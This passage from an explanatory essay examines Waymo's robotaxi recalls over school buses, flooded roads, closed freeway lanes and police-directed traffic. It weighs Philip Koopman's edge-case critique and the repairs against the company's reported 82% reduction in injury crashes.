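The car had interpreted the signal correctly but stopped obeying it once the officer was out of sight. A monitor that looks for unfamiliar images would probably have missed this, because a clear intersection looks ordinary. The car needed to keep track of something its sensors could no longer detect, as in the left turn discussed by Ma and colleagues, where the model fails to account for a hidden pedestrian.

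Waymo began sending out a repair in mid-September and finished on 6 November, almost six months after the crash. News reports mention no restriction in the meantime. The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* reports that the company filed this recall, 26E087, on the same day as the one for closed freeway lanes. By the end of November the whole fleet had been running the repair for less than a month, which is too short to judge it.

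### Familiar situations, handled badly

None of these situations was hard to foresee, although the cars failed in them for different reasons.

| Situation | Did the car detect it? | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Stopped school bus | In at least some cases | The car put clearing the way first, or a remote assistant gave a wrong answer |
| Flooded road | Yes | The car slowed down but didn't stop |
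| Closed freeway lane | Not always | The car missed the closure or gave other hazards more weight |
| Officer directing traffic | Yes, at first | The car moved off once it lost sight of the officer |

Whether these situations were out-of-distribution depends on Waymo's training data. Koopman would call all of them edge cases, because he defines an edge case as something under-represented in the training data and thinks any mistake without an equipment fault reveals one. This definition usefully stops a company from dismissing a failure as too rare to matter. But it can't show whether missing data caused a particular failure, because Koopman assumes it did. If Waymo's account is right, the school-bus fault came from a software change, and the training data might have included plenty of school buses.

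The cases therefore count against Waymo's preparation before release, because any reasonable list of test scenarios would include stopped school buses, floods, roadworks and police officers. A test suite might include all four and still miss the failures, for example if the officer never went out of view after signalling. But that combination is fairly obvious to anyone who considers how long an officer's order lasts.

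The August release was not widely deployed until about four weeks after its date. No known case comes from those weeks, perhaps because the first cars to run it met few school buses.

The problems with school buses and freeway closures are also evidence that the repairs were inadequate. In Koopman's billion-mile example, surprises are heavy-tailed, so after engineers repair one kind, the next surprise is almost always of a new kind. Waymo instead kept meeting the same few kinds, so finding more kinds would not have helped much here. This is weak evidence about the tail as a whole, because regulators tend to act on failures that recur, and a surprise that happened once and harmed nobody would probably not lead to a recall.

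Restricting the operational design domain (ODD) worked best where the company could draw the boundary on a map. A company can exclude every freeway with certainty, but floods depend on the weather, and an officer may start directing traffic anywhere. School buses are harder to exclude than freeways but easier than floods or officers. Koopman argues that Waymo should have put stopped school buses outside its ODD as soon as it saw its cars mishandling them. He points out that school districts publish bus stops and times, and Austin has had a bus-tracking app since 2016.

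The district's request would have taken the cars off the road for more than eight hours a day. If Waymo has correctly calculated how much safer its cars are than human drivers, moving all of those rides to human drivers might have caused more injuries than it prevented. Routing the cars around active bus stops would have avoided most of that harm, so the general safety figures are a poor reason to reject this narrower restriction.

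### Why the repairs may not have held

Koopman speculates about why retraining might fail on end-to-end systems, which learn the whole task from sensors to steering. He thinks this approach makes sophisticated behaviour easier to achieve, but that if such a system learns something bad, it can be hard to work out which training data will change it. In a modular system, an engineer might instead find the faulty rule and rewrite it. Koopman adds in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents* that the root cause of the school-bus incidents is unknown.

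Waymo instead traced the fault to a new prediction method interacting with an existing feature, and said its repair changed which of two considerations came first. It also rejects the description of its system as purely end-to-end. Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) reports the company's view that its competitors' growing reliance on single end-to-end systems introduces risks.

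The conjecture could still be right. *ML at Waymo* (Tsui, 2026) shows a "foundation model" made of three large learned parts that together turn sensor data into driving actions and predictions of what others will do. A learned behavior spread across those parts could be hard to remove even though the parts are separate. In the August fault, a change to one function caused trouble in another.

But the public evidence also fits explanations other than Koopman's. The January violation involved a mistake by an assistant, which no retraining of the driving software could have ruled out. Several faults that cause the same illegal manoeuvre would also look from outside like one persistent fault. Investigators could distinguish these possibilities by replaying the recordings from before November 2025 with the repaired software. If it still passed the buses in those recordings, the repair didn't fix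 the cases it was meant to fix. If it stopped for them but passed other buses, the repair worked but was too narrow. The NTSB's investigation may settle this, though Koopman expects the final report to take one to two years.

### How the cars can also have 82% fewer injury crashes

Waymo found that its cars were involved in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers over more than 270 million driverless miles through June 2026, Fortune reported in November. Reductions were already large by the end of 2025. Tsui gives figures of between 82% and 92% for three classes of serious crash, over more than 170 million miles through that December. The comparison comes from the company, but the difference is large, and nothing in the recalls contradicts it.

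The simplest reason is that the two records cover different events. Waymo reported no collisions from the closed-lane incidents or from the school-bus fault that led to a recall. A car that passes a school bus without hitting anyone doesn't appear in the injury figures.

A large average improvement can also hide a weakness in rare situations. Suppose human drivers would have 100 injury crashes over some distance, one of them in situations like those in the recalls, and Waymo's cars would have 18 over the same distance. If the cars were five times as dangerous as people in those situations, five of their 18 crashes would happen there, but their total would still be 82% lower than the human total.

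Waymo's 270 million miles are too few to show that its cars are unlikely to kill a child near a school bus. From 2014 to 2023, vehicles other than the bus struck and killed 36 children near school buses in the United States, according to a federal figure that FOX 7 Austin quotes. Americans drive roughly 3.2 trillion miles a year, so that is about one death per 900 billion miles. If Waymo's cars were a hundred times as dangerous to these children as ordinary traffic, they would still have had only about a 3% chance of killing one in 270 million miles. The absence of such deaths so far therefore doesn't rule out a serious danger, and violations are the only early warning available.

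Many versions of the software also contributed to these miles, and the current one has driven only some of them. Koopman makes this objection to safety claims based on accumulated mileage, and the August release shows how an update can weaken a skill that the software seemed to have demonstrated over earlier miles.

The Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026) reports that accidents involving Waymo's cars in Los Angeles tripled in a year, while its analysis of federal data shows the company's crash rate per million miles falling. Crashes rose despite the lower rate because the cars drove more. If cars drive four times as far and crash three-quarters as often per mile, for example, they have three times as many crashes. A growing fleet also encounters more construction zones and school buses, so the public may see more failures even while the software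 improves.

It is harder to say whether the cars are worse than people at stopping for school buses. Koopman compares 24 violations by about 200 Waymo cars in Austin with roughly 7,000 by the area's 700,000 residents. He concludes that the cars are far worse, with 12 violations per 100 cars against one per 100 people. But a robotaxi is on the road all day. If each one drives five times as far as a typical resident, its violation rate per mile is about 2.4 times the residents' rate, rather than 12 times.

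Koopman also thinks people learn better from their mistakes, because about 98% of the drivers who got a ticket in the first semester didn't get a second. That is weaker evidence than it seems, because if tickets fell at random on 1% of drivers, about 99% of those ticketed would avoid another without having learned anything. The district's total number of violations is better evidence, because it fell from between 10,000 and 12,000 a year to just over 7,000 after the cameras arrived.

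Koopman's underlying objection doesn't depend on that comparison. He wants a robotaxi to be at least as safe as a careful, competent human driver in every situation, whereas Waymo answers complaints about school buses with its overall record on injuries to pedestrians. That record is the better guide to how many people the cars will hurt across a city, but a poor guide to what a car will do when a child steps off a bus. Engineers need to know how the car will behave in that situation to decide whether their last repair worked.
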